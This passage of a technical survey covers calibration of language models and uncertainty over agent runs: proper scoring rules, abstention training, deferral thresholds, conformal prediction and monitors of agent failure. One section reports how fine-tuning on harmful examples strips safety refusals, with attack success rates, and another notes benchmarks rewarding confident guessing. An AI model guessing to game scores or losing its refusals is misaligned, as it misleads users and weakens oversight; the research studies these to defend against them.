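However, training a model to imitate example answers can also harm its calibration. The supervised stage of Tülu 3 quadrupled the number of confident errors, and *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can significantly degrade calibration in other languages. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training data. One remedy that requires little extra computation is label smoothing, which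 trains the model to give the correct token slightly less than full probability. It reduced calibration error for every combination of model and dataset in the multilingual study, with little loss of accuracy.

Fine-tuning can also change how well a score ranks answers. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured this with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for random rejection and 1 for perfect rejection. After supervised fine-tuning, the ratio for average token probability rose from 0.06 to 0.35 on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, but stayed near zero on GSM8K. Scores shifted by as much as 0.29 from one pass through the data to the next, so a threshold chosen before fine-tuning, or even halfway through it, may be useless afterwards.

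Most of these measurements come from open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. Outsiders can't repeat the token-probability tests on most of the newest commercial models.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Rewarding only correct answers also favours guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, which is more than abstaining scores. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks score answers this way, so developers who optimise for them encourage guessing.

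A proper scoring rule changes the incentive. It asks the model for a confidence q as well as an answer, and gives the best average score when q equals the true chance of being right. The Brier score is the most familiar example. Its penalty is (1 − q)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, the expected penalties are:

- Reporting 0.6 costs 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24.
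- Reporting 1.0 costs 0.6 × 0² + 0.4 × 1², or 0.40.

If a model states confidence q in an answer that has probability p of being right, its expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q = p.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine this penalty with the usual reward for correctness:

R = 1[right] − (q − 1[right])²

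The bracket is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When the model's stated confidence equals its probability p of being right, the expected reward is p², so an answer that is right 90% of the time earns 0.81 on average and one that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36. The model therefore still gains by finding better answers. A logarithmic penalty would remove this incentive. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated with 60% confidence, the expected penalty is 0.67 and the expected reward is −0.07. The model would do better to give an answer that is certain to be wrong, with zero confidence, for a reward of 0.

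Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) teaches a model to report low confidence when it guesses. It doesn't stop the model from guessing, since even an answer with a 10% chance of being correct earns an average reward of 0.01 if the model reports 10% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, leaving many questions without enough evidence to answer them. In a separate run, they trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a numerical confidence score.

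| Training data and reward | Accuracy, same domain | Calibration error, same domain | Accuracy, other domains | Calibration error, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
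| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR removes most of the calibration error in the domain it trains on and lowers accuracy there by less than a percentage point. On unfamiliar tasks, the calibration error is about half that of ordinary training, but still large. The model also sometimes gives high confidence to contradictory answers on different attempts at the same question.

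The untrained model's error of 0.53 is consistent with the finding that base models are well calibrated, because the two studies measure different things. Nakkiran and colleagues count how often sampled answers agree, while Damani and colleagues ask the model to write down its confidence as a number. A base model's answers can vary in the right proportions even if it can't state those proportions.

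After ordinary training, the average probability of the answer's tokens was still somewhat useful on HotpotQA. Its AUROC was 0.72, slightly better than the 0.69 of RLCR's stated confidence, although its calibration error was 0.36. A developer with labelled examples from that domain could rescale this score and might not need RLCR. On mathematics, the same score had an AUROC of only 0.52.

Most of the improvement in calibration comes from the reward rather than the written analysis of uncertainty. Without that analysis, the RLCR model's calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and it used 113 tokens per answer instead of 249. Asking the ordinarily trained model to write such an analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

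Later work tries to improve how models state their confidence. Models trained with such rewards still tend to report the same few high confidence values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a supervised warm-up that teaches the model to vary its stated confidence. On the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, with reasoning limited to 10,000 tokens, this reduced RLCR's calibration error from 0.23 to 0.11. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier score but also uses the confidence the model expresses while reasoning.

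### Rewarding and penalising low entropy

Token entropy can replace a model's stated confidence. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *From Meta-Thought to Execution*, measure the highest token entropy, H_max, among the numbers a model calculates while solving a mathematics problem. The model gets an extra reward of 0.1 × exp(−H_max) if its final answer is right and a penalty of 0.3 × exp(−H_max) if it is wrong. The reward is 0.09 and the penalty 0.27 when H_max is 0.1 nats, and they fall to 0.02 and 0.07 when it is 1.5 nats. Unlike a reward for low entropy alone, this method requires an answer key and penalizes confident errors.

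The reward is not a proper scoring rule, however, because its average is not highest when the confidence equals the probability of being right. If c stands for exp(−H_max), an answer with probability p of being right earns c × [0.1p − 0.3(1 − p)] on average. The bracket is positive when p is above 0.75 and negative when p is below it, so the average reward is highest with c as close to 1 as possible above that threshold and as close to 0 as possible below it. An answer that is right 60% of the time therefore earns the most with the lowest possible confidence. This might suit a system that only has to accept or reject answers, but it won't produce accurate percentages.

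The extra reward raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 0.9 to 2.2 points across four models. On three of the four models, basing the reward on the average or lowest entropy instead of the highest was slightly worse than using no confidence reward.

The evidence on confidence is weaker. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of wrong answers with confidence (c) above 0.5 was 24% after standard training and 15% with the new method. The share of right answers above 0.5 rose from 20% to 32%, so about two thirds of them still scored 0.5 or less. The new method also used different supervised training beforehand, so the entropy reward may not account for all of the improvement. Wang and Zhang do not report calibration error.

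### Training a model to abstain

Some developers would rather have no answer than an uncertain one. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, teach this without an answer key:

1. Generate a standard answer to each training question at a low temperature, and ten more at a high one.
2. Compute semantic entropy from the ten.
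3. If it is above a threshold, make "I don't know the answer" the target reply. Otherwise keep the standard answer as the target.
4. Fine-tune the model on these targets.

The method therefore keeps a wrong answer as a target if the model repeats it every time.

To judge the result they use a distance that penalises both wrong answers and missed right ones. With I wrong and C right answers to D questions, it is

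√[(I² + (D − C)²) / (2D²)]

A perfect model scores 0. One that answers every question with 70% accuracy scores 0.30, and one that answers only ten of 2,500 questions with the same accuracy scores 0.71. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuning reduced the average distance from 0.467 to 0.428 for short answers and from 0.380 to 0.364 for full sentences. The paper's headline reduction of 30.1% is relative to another fine-tuning method that did worse than no fine-tuning. On full sentences, semantic entropy also did worse than no fine-tuning when a weaker model compared meanings.

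The cost can be much higher on unfamiliar questions. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, fine-tuned the same model on ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts, where its accuracy fell only from 48.8% to 45.9%. On TriviaQA it fell from 68.4% to 24.0%. Their published scores imply roughly the following outcomes per 100 TriviaQA questions:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
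|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 32 | 0 |
| Supervised, semantic entropy | 24 | 14 | 62 |
| GRPO, semantic entropy | 47 | 18 | 34 |
| FiSCoRe | 62 | 19 | 19 |

Supervised training cut wrong answers by more than half, but the original model had correctly answered about 38 of the 62 questions that the trained model refused. GRPO training on the same data kept nearly twice as many right answers. Much of the loss in right answers therefore comes from supervised training rather than from using semantic entropy as a signal.

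FiSCoRe, An and Xu's own method, scores each answer separately. The model gives ten answers to a question and marks each one "sure" or "unsure". It earns a reward for "sure" if at least five of the ten share that answer's meaning, or for "unsure" if fewer do. A second reward for correct answers discourages the model from repeating the same wrong answer, so the method needs an answer key. Per 100 questions, a model trained with FiSCoRe gets about 38 more right and about five more wrong than one given supervised training.

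### Keeping refusals during later fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a safety-trained model for a new task can also erase its confidence in refusing. Wang, Shi and colleagues (*Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, 2026) trace this loss to a small set of tokens. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reply to harmful questions and, at every position in the replies, compared the probability it gave each vocabulary token with the probability the base model gave. They called the 50 tokens with the largest average increase over the base model "safety tokens". The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant".

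Raising the scores of the safety tokens in the base model cut the success rate of harmful prompts from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising those of 50 random tokens had almost no effect. Blocking the safety tokens increased the success rate only to 41.5%, so they are effective at triggering refusals but less necessary for them. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the Instruct model on school mathematics mixed with harmful examples, both its confidence in the safety tokens and its safety fell during training.

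The PACT method adds a penalty when the model's probabilities for these tokens drift from those of the original model, but lets the probabilities of other tokens change freely. The original model is less likely to refuse when given a harmful example that already contains a compliant reply. PACT therefore mixes in a second set of reference probabilities, which the original model computes from the reply without the user's request.

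The researchers fine-tuned models on 4,500 task examples and 500 harmful examples. The attack figures are the percentage of HarmBench prompts that led to a harmful reply.

| Model and task | Task accuracy: original / plain / PACT | Attack success: original / plain / PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.6 / 81.7 / 80.9 | 7.0 / 94.5 / 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, film-review sentiment | 87.2 / 95.9 / 92.8 | 7.0 / 95.0 / 20.5 |
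| Qwen2.5-7B, news topics | 83.2 / 89.9 / 89.1 | 7.0 / 95.0 / 13.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 73.4 / 75.6 / 75.8 | 9.5 / 87.0 / 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, mathematics | 73.5 / 75.7 / 79.8 | 0.0 / 86.0 / 14.5 |

PACT prevents most of the damage but lowers Qwen's score on the new task by 0.8 to 3.1 points. It preserves refusals only partly. Even with PACT, Qwen answered 29.5% of harmful prompts after the mathematics training, four times its original rate. With no harmful examples in the news data, plain fine-tuning barely affected safety (8.0% attack success). PACT reduced attack success to 6.0% but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

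The choice of tokens explains less of PACT's success than the paper's title suggests. On the news task, attack success was 73.0% with a penalty on the whole vocabulary and 69.0% with the penalty restricted to the safety tokens. Giving more weight to the most important tokens lowered it to 51.5%, and adding the reference probabilities computed without the request lowered it to 10.5%. Wang and colleagues did not test whether PACT makes models refuse harmless requests, which is a real possibility because the method protects the opening words of a refusal.

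## Estimating uncertainty over an agent's whole run

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search engine, a database or a command line. A developer can score the agent's confidence at each step with the methods described so far, but a user wants to know whether the whole task will succeed. Step scores alone aren't enough to predict this, because later steps depend on earlier ones and some of the uncertainty comes from outside the model.

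### Where the uncertainty comes from

Many agents follow a pattern called ReAct. The model reasons about what to do next, takes an action such as a search, and reasons again with the result added to its context. The full sequence of steps, tool calls and observations on one task is called a trajectory, or run. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books flights. It asks for the user's ID, looks up the account, asks about dates or budget, and then makes the reservation.

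Every part of this loop can add uncertainty. The user might not mention a preferred airport, the model might not know the refund rules, and the database might return an old price. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lists five sources: ambiguous requests, gaps in the model's knowledge, unreliable tools and environments, errors carried over from earlier steps, and false agreement among agents that work together.

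Oh and colleagues write the total as a sum:

U(run) = U(request) + Σ [U(Aᵢ | history) + U(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, state)]

Aᵢ is the agent's action at step i, and Oᵢ is the observation it then receives from a user or tool. The agent's token probabilities measure only the action terms. A developer could have the agent's model score the observations too, as a perplexity filter scores a prompt. Oh and colleagues tried this on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a second model plays the customer. The agent's scores for the customer's messages differed markedly from those of the model that wrote them, so the agent's scores are a poor measure of how unpredictable the customer was.

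### Why accurate step confidence is not enough

Even when an agent's confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated, its chance of completing the whole run depends on how errors are related across steps. For example, an agent might have a 95% chance of getting each step right on a task that needs ten right steps. If errors are independent, all ten steps succeed with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If errors always coincide, the same 5% of runs go wrong at every step and the other 95% succeed. If no run ever contains two errors, each step spoils a different 5% of runs and only 50% succeed.

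Lin and colleagues prove that calibrated steps do not guarantee a calibrated run, and they work out how large the discrepancy can be. Let p_k be how often step k succeeds overall, and q_k how often it succeeds when every earlier step has gone well. The chance that the whole run succeeds is exactly q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T. Multiplying the p values instead gives an error no larger than the sum of the gaps between q_k and p_k. The gap at each step is

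q_k − p_k = ρ_k √(p_k(1 − p_k)) √((1 − R_{k−1}) / R_{k−1})

where R_{k−1} is the chance that all steps before k were right, and ρ_k is the correlation between success at step k and a clean record up to that point. The last factor grows as clean records become rarer. If p_k is 0.95 and the correlation is 0.1, the gap is 0.7 percentage points when 90% of runs have a clean record and 3.3 points when only 30% do. Weak dependence therefore matters more in long runs. The proof assumes that one failed step ruins the task, which doesn't hold for an agent that notices a failed search and tries another.

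Lin and colleagues measured this effect in ALFWorld, a simulated household where they gave agents up to 50 steps per task. They used a planning program to check each step, and counted it as right if it did not take the agent further from the goal. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the step success rates gave a prediction that 49% of runs would be free of errors after 20 steps, but 62% were. After 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the true figure was 27%.

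Overconfidence has the opposite effect, making the product too high. If the agent reports 97% confidence at each of ten independent steps but its true success rate is 95%, the product is 74% instead of 60%. In another test by Lin and colleagues, a model answered chains of four unrelated questions. Its calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 on single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 on whole chains when they multiplied its confidences. In the one condition where errors were correlated, overconfidence had about ten times the effect of the correlation.

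### Combining step scores

There are other ways to turn step scores into one number. If an agent's confidence is 0.99 in nine steps and 0.5 in one, the product is 0.46, the minimum is 0.50 and the average is 0.94. As with tokens, the average hides one doubtful step and the product penalises long runs (fifty steps at 0.99 give 0.61). The minimum avoids both problems, but it doesn't distinguish one doubtful step from five.

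Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, weight each step by how well the run seems to be going:

U_run = √[(1/N) Σ (WᵢUᵢ)²]

N is the number of steps, Uᵢ is the uncertainty of step i, based on the average log-probability of its tokens, and Wᵢ is the step's weight. Squaring gives the most uncertain steps more influence. For example, uncertainties of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 average 0.40, but this formula gives 0.49 if all the weights are 1, and 0.94 if the last step's weight is 2 instead.

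To set the weights, a small language model measures how far the run has drifted from the question and how poorly each observation matches the action before it. A hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen condition from a series of measurements, then estimates whether the agent is on course, moderately off course or far off course. Training the hidden Markov model requires runs labelled by hand.

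Zhao and colleagues tested SAUP on question answering with web lookups. The table shows AUROC for wrong answers, with Llama 3 8B first and GPT-4o second:

| Score | HotpotQA | MMLU | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step only | 0.664 / 0.772 | 0.555 / 0.607 | 0.554 / 0.710 |
| Average over steps | 0.695 / 0.781 | 0.621 / 0.609 | 0.576 / 0.711 |
| Same formula, equal weights | 0.717 / 0.782 | 0.624 / 0.612 | 0.584 / 0.723 |
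| SAUP | 0.771 / 0.778 | 0.669 / 0.626 | 0.787 / 0.809 |

Using all the steps helped a little, and the weights helped a lot only on StrategyQA, where the test used 229 true-or-false questions that each need several facts. For GPT-4o on HotpotQA, the plain average worked as well as the weighted one. The weights also add information beyond the model's confidence, because a run that has drifted from the question is probably going wrong however confident the model is.

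Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, separate the uncertainty that arises at a step from the uncertainty it inherits. Imagine an agent that is equally likely to open either of two files and, once it has opened one, is certain what to type. During the run, the second step has an entropy of zero. Seen from the start of the task, what the agent will type has an entropy of 0.69 nats, all inherited from the choice of file. In general,

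H(y_t | x) = H(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}, x) + inherited uncertainty

where y_t is the decision at step t, x is the task, and the inherited part is the mutual information between this decision and the earlier ones. Computing it exactly would mean exploring every possible run. UProp has the agent draft ten decisions at each step and carry out one of them at random. If the ten drafts are nearly identical, the step passes on little uncertainty, and if they differ it passes on more. The procedure repeats for ten runs.

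A six-step task therefore takes 600 drafts instead of six. The agent also has to do the task ten times, which is impractical for jobs like sending an email unless the developer has a test copy of the environment. On Linux tasks from the AgentBench benchmark, UProp's average AUROC across five models was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for predictive entropy averaged over the same samples. After the first few steps, most of the uncertainty was inherited from earlier steps, and leaving out the inherited part lowered the AUROC by 4 to 7 points.

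In *From Sequence to Structure*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on six newer models and three benchmarks: τ²-bench, command-line tasks and GAIA (a set of problems for general assistants). The choice of model affected AUROC far more than the choice of method. SAUP's average AUROC ranged from 0.52 on GPT-OSS-120B to 0.84 on Gemma 4 31B, and UProp's ranged from 0.57 to 0.84 on the same two models. Plain sequence probability scored 0.46 on GPT-OSS-120B and 0.82 on Gemma 4 31B.

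### Stated confidence and the step number

An agent can also state how likely it is to succeed, which adds only a line of output per step. Lin and colleagues collected such forecasts at every step and compared them with a baseline that knew only the step number. The agents answered HotpotQA questions in at most six steps (three on average) or carried out ALFWorld tasks in at most 50 (34 to 38 on average). The AUROC values below pool all the steps of all the runs:

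| Model and task | Runs | Success rate | Stated forecast | Product of step confidences | Step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 300 | 66% | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 512 | 51% | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 416 | 32% | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 |

With Qwen2.5-32B, the difference between the stated forecast and the step number was too small to be reliable. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered the same 300 questions, and its forecasts ranked outcomes clearly better than the step number, which was no better than chance. But Gemini was overconfident at every step, and its calibration error was twice that of Qwen2.5-32B. On ALFWorld, the step number ranked outcomes much better than the stated forecast, because successful runs finish early while failing ones continue towards the limit.

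Pooling the steps puts stated confidence at a disadvantage in this comparison, because it sets step 5 of one run against step 45 of another. Runs at the same step all share one step number, so among them the step number's AUROC is 0.5. Pooling may also explain Llama's AUROC of 0.293. The study's figures imply that Llama's average forecast was at most about 62% in the first ten steps and at least 83% in the last ten, when at least four in five of the remaining runs would fail. Forecasts that rise like this produce a low pooled AUROC even if they rank runs correctly at each step. Lin and colleagues conclude that a monitor relying on Llama's forecasts would do worse than one ignoring them, which is true if the monitor uses a single fixed threshold, but not necessarily if it uses a different threshold for each step.

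On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts were on average 12 points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. All four combinations of model and task showed overconfidence late in the run. An overall calibration score hides this drift because the early and late errors partly cancel. Rescaling doesn't solve the problem. For Llama, it cut the calibration error to almost zero by giving nearly every step the same probability, so its forecasts can't be used to tell which runs will fail.

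The agents were also confident in their first mistakes. On ALFWorld, the first wrong step came about a third of the way through Qwen's runs and a fifth of the way through Llama's, and both models gave that action a confidence of about 85%. In roughly 60% of these runs, the agent later recovered the lost progress, but only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the steps spent on recovery.

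### How early a warning arrives

A warning that a run will fail is most useful before the agent has spent much time and money on it. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how early uncertainty scores can predict failure on long research tasks. Five open-weight models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, answered questions from BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, which require persistent searching for obscure facts, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The agents could search the web and read pages up to 80 times. They stated their confidence at every step and attempted each question eight times.

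At the last step, stated confidence separated failed runs from successful ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any score based on token probabilities had an AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62, and classifiers that combined five scores did no better than stated confidence alone. Flagging every run with halfway confidence below 90% would catch 96% of failures, but only 64% of flagged runs would fail, compared with 62% of all runs.

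Li and colleagues attribute this to path switching, where an agent gives up one line of search and starts another. They found explicit changes of direction in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. Confidence halfway through a run often refers to an approach that the agent will soon drop. The correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 in the five steps before the last switch and had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. This fits their explanation, but the later steps are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent may simply have found more evidence.

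Early confidence was more informative on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, than on BrowseComp. Halfway through a run, its AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested, and the agents changed direction less often. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because commands create and alter files, so an early mistake constrains what comes later, whereas an agent can abandon a fruitless search. Monitoring a live run would be harder than this test suggests, because nobody knows when a run is halfway through until it ends.

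### Repetition and stagnation

An agent's behaviour may reveal problems that its probabilities do not. Ma and colleagues examined failed runs and used a risk score to find the most abnormal step in each. At those steps, the average score was 0.98 for repetition and 0.88 for stagnation, and the steps were spread throughout the runs instead of clustering near the end. With Qwen3.5-27B, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.205 on airline tasks from τ²-bench and 0.301 on retail tasks, both well below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the model was usually more confident in the runs that failed.

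The contrast is weaker than it looks because Ma and colleagues measured repetition only in failed runs, and successful agents may repeat themselves too, for example when checking a list of orders one by one. The result for sequence probability also seems unstable. Random scoring had an AUROC of 0.441 on the same airline tasks instead of the expected 0.5, which suggests a small sample. In the study's main results, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.547 for the same model on τ²-bench.

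Ma and colleagues built a method called RUPA on this idea, and its test results are more convincing. RUPA links each step to related earlier steps, for example when an action repeats an earlier one or responds to an error message, and passes uncertainty along these links. It had the highest average AUROC on all six models, though its lead over the next best method was only 0.01 to 0.05. On MiniMax-M2.7, replacing the links with random ones lowered the AUROC from 0.718 to 0.681, so the pattern of links carries some information. RUPA helped most where token entropy was low. Among MiniMax-M2.7's most confident GAIA runs, scores based on token probabilities did no better than chance, while RUPA's AUROC was about 0.85.

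*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) predicts failure during a run from observable behaviour rather than token probabilities. Its training labels mark the first critical error that the agent never corrects, which separates the sound part of a run from the part heading for failure. A monitor like this could work with commercial models that no longer return token probabilities.

### Which tasks need a whole-run score

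In February 2026, Oh and colleagues argued that uncertainty should be scored over an agent's whole run, not just its final answer, because errors spread through a long interaction and can end in an action that is hard to undo. A good score should also fall when the agent resolves a doubt, for instance by asking the user for a date. Simple averages don't distinguish actions that gather information from those that commit the agent to a result. In a pilot on τ²-bench with GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5, averages of token-based scores and stated confidence had AUROCs of only 0.47 to 0.69. In the telecom tasks, uncertainty even fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than towards the end of successful ones.

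The results of Li and colleagues point the other way for research tasks, where confidence at the last step beat every way of combining confidence over the run. The studies cover different kinds of work, and a useful distinction is whether the agent's actions have lasting effects. The last column gives the range of AUROC across models (and, for the research tasks, across benchmarks):

| Study | Tasks | Lasting effects | Score | AUROC at the end of the run |
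|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Questions with web lookups | No | UProp | 0.54–0.77 |
| Duan and colleagues | Linux tasks | Yes | UProp | 0.70–0.81 |
| Li and colleagues | Long web research | No | Last stated confidence | 0.74–0.92 |
| Li and colleagues | Command line | Yes | Last stated confidence | 0.79–0.87 |
| Ma and colleagues | Command line | Yes | RUPA | 0.50–0.82 |
| Ma and colleagues | Customer service | Yes | RUPA | 0.58–0.88 |
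| Oh and colleagues | Customer service | Yes | Average stated confidence | 0.52–0.69 |

Lasting effects help explain why early confidence is informative on some tasks, but they don't show that a finished run needs an elaborate score. Two of the studies tested Qwen3.5-27B on the same command-line benchmark. The model's last stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.851 in one study, while RUPA had 0.594 and SAUP 0.491 in the other. The gap is only suggestive because the set-ups differed. Still, Ma and colleagues left stated confidence out of their main comparison, and it may have been the strongest competitor.

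The case for scoring the whole run is strongest in customer service, because stated confidence did poorly there in both studies that tried it. One possible reason is that a customer-service agent can break a company rule without noticing, whereas a research agent can check its answer against every clue in the question. Averaging may also have hurt the results of Oh and colleagues, because Li and colleagues found the last step more informative than the average. On AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps, *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) reports an AUROC of up to 0.73 for a classifier that summarises 14 uncertainty scores over the finished run.

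As with single answers, high uncertainty at one step may mean only that the agent has several good options. Distinguishing this from ignorance requires labels for individual steps, but Oh and colleagues found that only 4 of 44 agent benchmarks label every turn.

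## When an uncertain agent should ask, stop or try again

An uncertainty score is useful to an agent only if using it leads to better decisions than ignoring it. An uncertain agent can carry on, ask a person, hand over to a stronger model, quit or start again. The right choice depends on the drawbacks of each option and whether it would help, as well as on how likely the agent is to be wrong.

### Setting a threshold from costs

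Suppose an action has probability p of being wrong, a mistake would cost L, and asking the user costs c. If asking always prevents the mistake, the agent should act when

p × L < c

and ask otherwise, so the threshold is p = c / L. Suppose asking takes $1 of the user's time, and the agent has a 5% chance of being wrong:

| Action | Cost of a mistake | Threshold | Expected loss at 5% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
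| Move a file, which the user can move back | $4 | 25% | $0.20 | Act |
| Send a payment that nobody can recall | $500 | 0.2% | $25 | Ask |

With one threshold for both actions, the agent would either interrupt the user over trivial doubts about files or let risky payments through.

Lin and colleagues trace this kind of rule to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that can decline to answer. They also describe a later version, learning to defer, which accounts for the person's mistakes. If the user would pick the wrong account 1% of the time, asking costs $1 plus an expected $5, and the payment threshold rises to 1.2%.

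The rule works only if the score is an accurate probability, so the developer has to calibrate it first. Calibration is hardest for irreversible actions, where thresholds are very low. At an error rate of 0.2%, only one action in 500 goes wrong, so a developer would need thousands of labelled actions to check the estimate. Requiring confirmation for every large payment may be more sensible.

Asking too often can also reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire as requests pile up, and finds that safety is highest when the agent refers only some of its actions to them. Reviewers also disagree about which actions are risky. On 125 agent actions, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

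Lin and colleagues describe a method that picks the question expected to most reduce uncertainty about the user's intention. Suppose the user is equally likely to want any of four flights, two from each of two airports. Asking which airport the user prefers removes 0.69 of the 1.39 nats of uncertainty, while asking whether the user wants one particular flight removes 0.56 on average. The agent should ask only if the expected reduction in uncertainty justifies interrupting the user.

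Some systems set the threshold from a budget instead. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small model passes a step to a larger one when its uncertainty is above a threshold. The developer picks the threshold that brings the average number of large-model calls closest to a target on past runs. This controls spending but not the error rate. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (2026) describes the threshold as heuristic and notes that reliable guarantees need explicit calibration.

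### Planning with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from a target success rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that plan with a language model. Their method, KnowNo, works as follows:

1. The model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model chooses among them, and the system reads the probability of each letter.
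3. On past scenarios with known right answers, the developer computes one minus the probability of the right option.
4. The developer sorts these scores and picks a cut-off q that is high enough for the target success rate.
5. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with probability at least 1 − q. If one option remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

With 99 past scenarios and a target of 85%, q is the 85th lowest score. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. When told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, the robot might give the plastic bowl a probability of 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30. It keeps both options, so it asks which bowl to use. If the probabilities were 0.85 and 0.10, it would keep only the plastic bowl and put it in the microwave without asking.

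The guarantee comes from ranking the new scenario's score among the scores from past scenarios. If the new scenario resembles the past ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so the right option has at least an 85% chance of passing. The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated for this to hold. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the method still met its target but asked for help more often.

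Tasks with several steps need a different calculation, because a guarantee for each step does not carry over to the whole task. Ren and colleagues score each past task by the lowest confidence the model assigned to any correct step, and set one cut-off for whole tasks.

The researchers tested this on a robot arm sorting toy food, with a target of 75%, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. The simple method in the table adds options, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability passes a set level. The researchers tuned that level so that the method's planning success matched KnowNo's.

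| Test and method | Right plan | Task completed | Steps on which the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting, simple method | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, simple method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

With KnowNo, the robot asked for help less often than with the simple method for the same planning success, but it still asked at least once in 92% of trials in the sorting test.

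The guarantee assumes that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration set, that people answer faithfully, that the text given to the model fully describes the scene, and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. The last assumption evidently failed in the kitchen, where the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of tasks. The guarantee is also an average that counts all failures equally. A robot could meet an 85% target while mishandling every metal bowl, if such cases were rare enough.

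Researchers have since applied conformal methods to software agents. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies conformal risk control to LLM tool calls, with separate control for different roles. Moving from robots to software raises problems. A developer can calibrate a robot's choice among five options over a short list, but a coding agent can write any command, and two different commands may do the same job. Lin and colleagues warn that the steps of a run depend on one another, so calibrating each step separately breaks the usual conformal assumption. KnowNo also relies on option probabilities, which most of the newest commercial models no longer return.

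### Letting agents quit

An agent can also stop without a computed score. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, door locks and medical records. The user's requests were harmless but left out important details. For example, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

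The researchers compared an ordinary agent prompt with one that allowed the agent to quit at any time and one that required it to quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. Quitting therefore depended on the model's own judgment of when the instruction applied.

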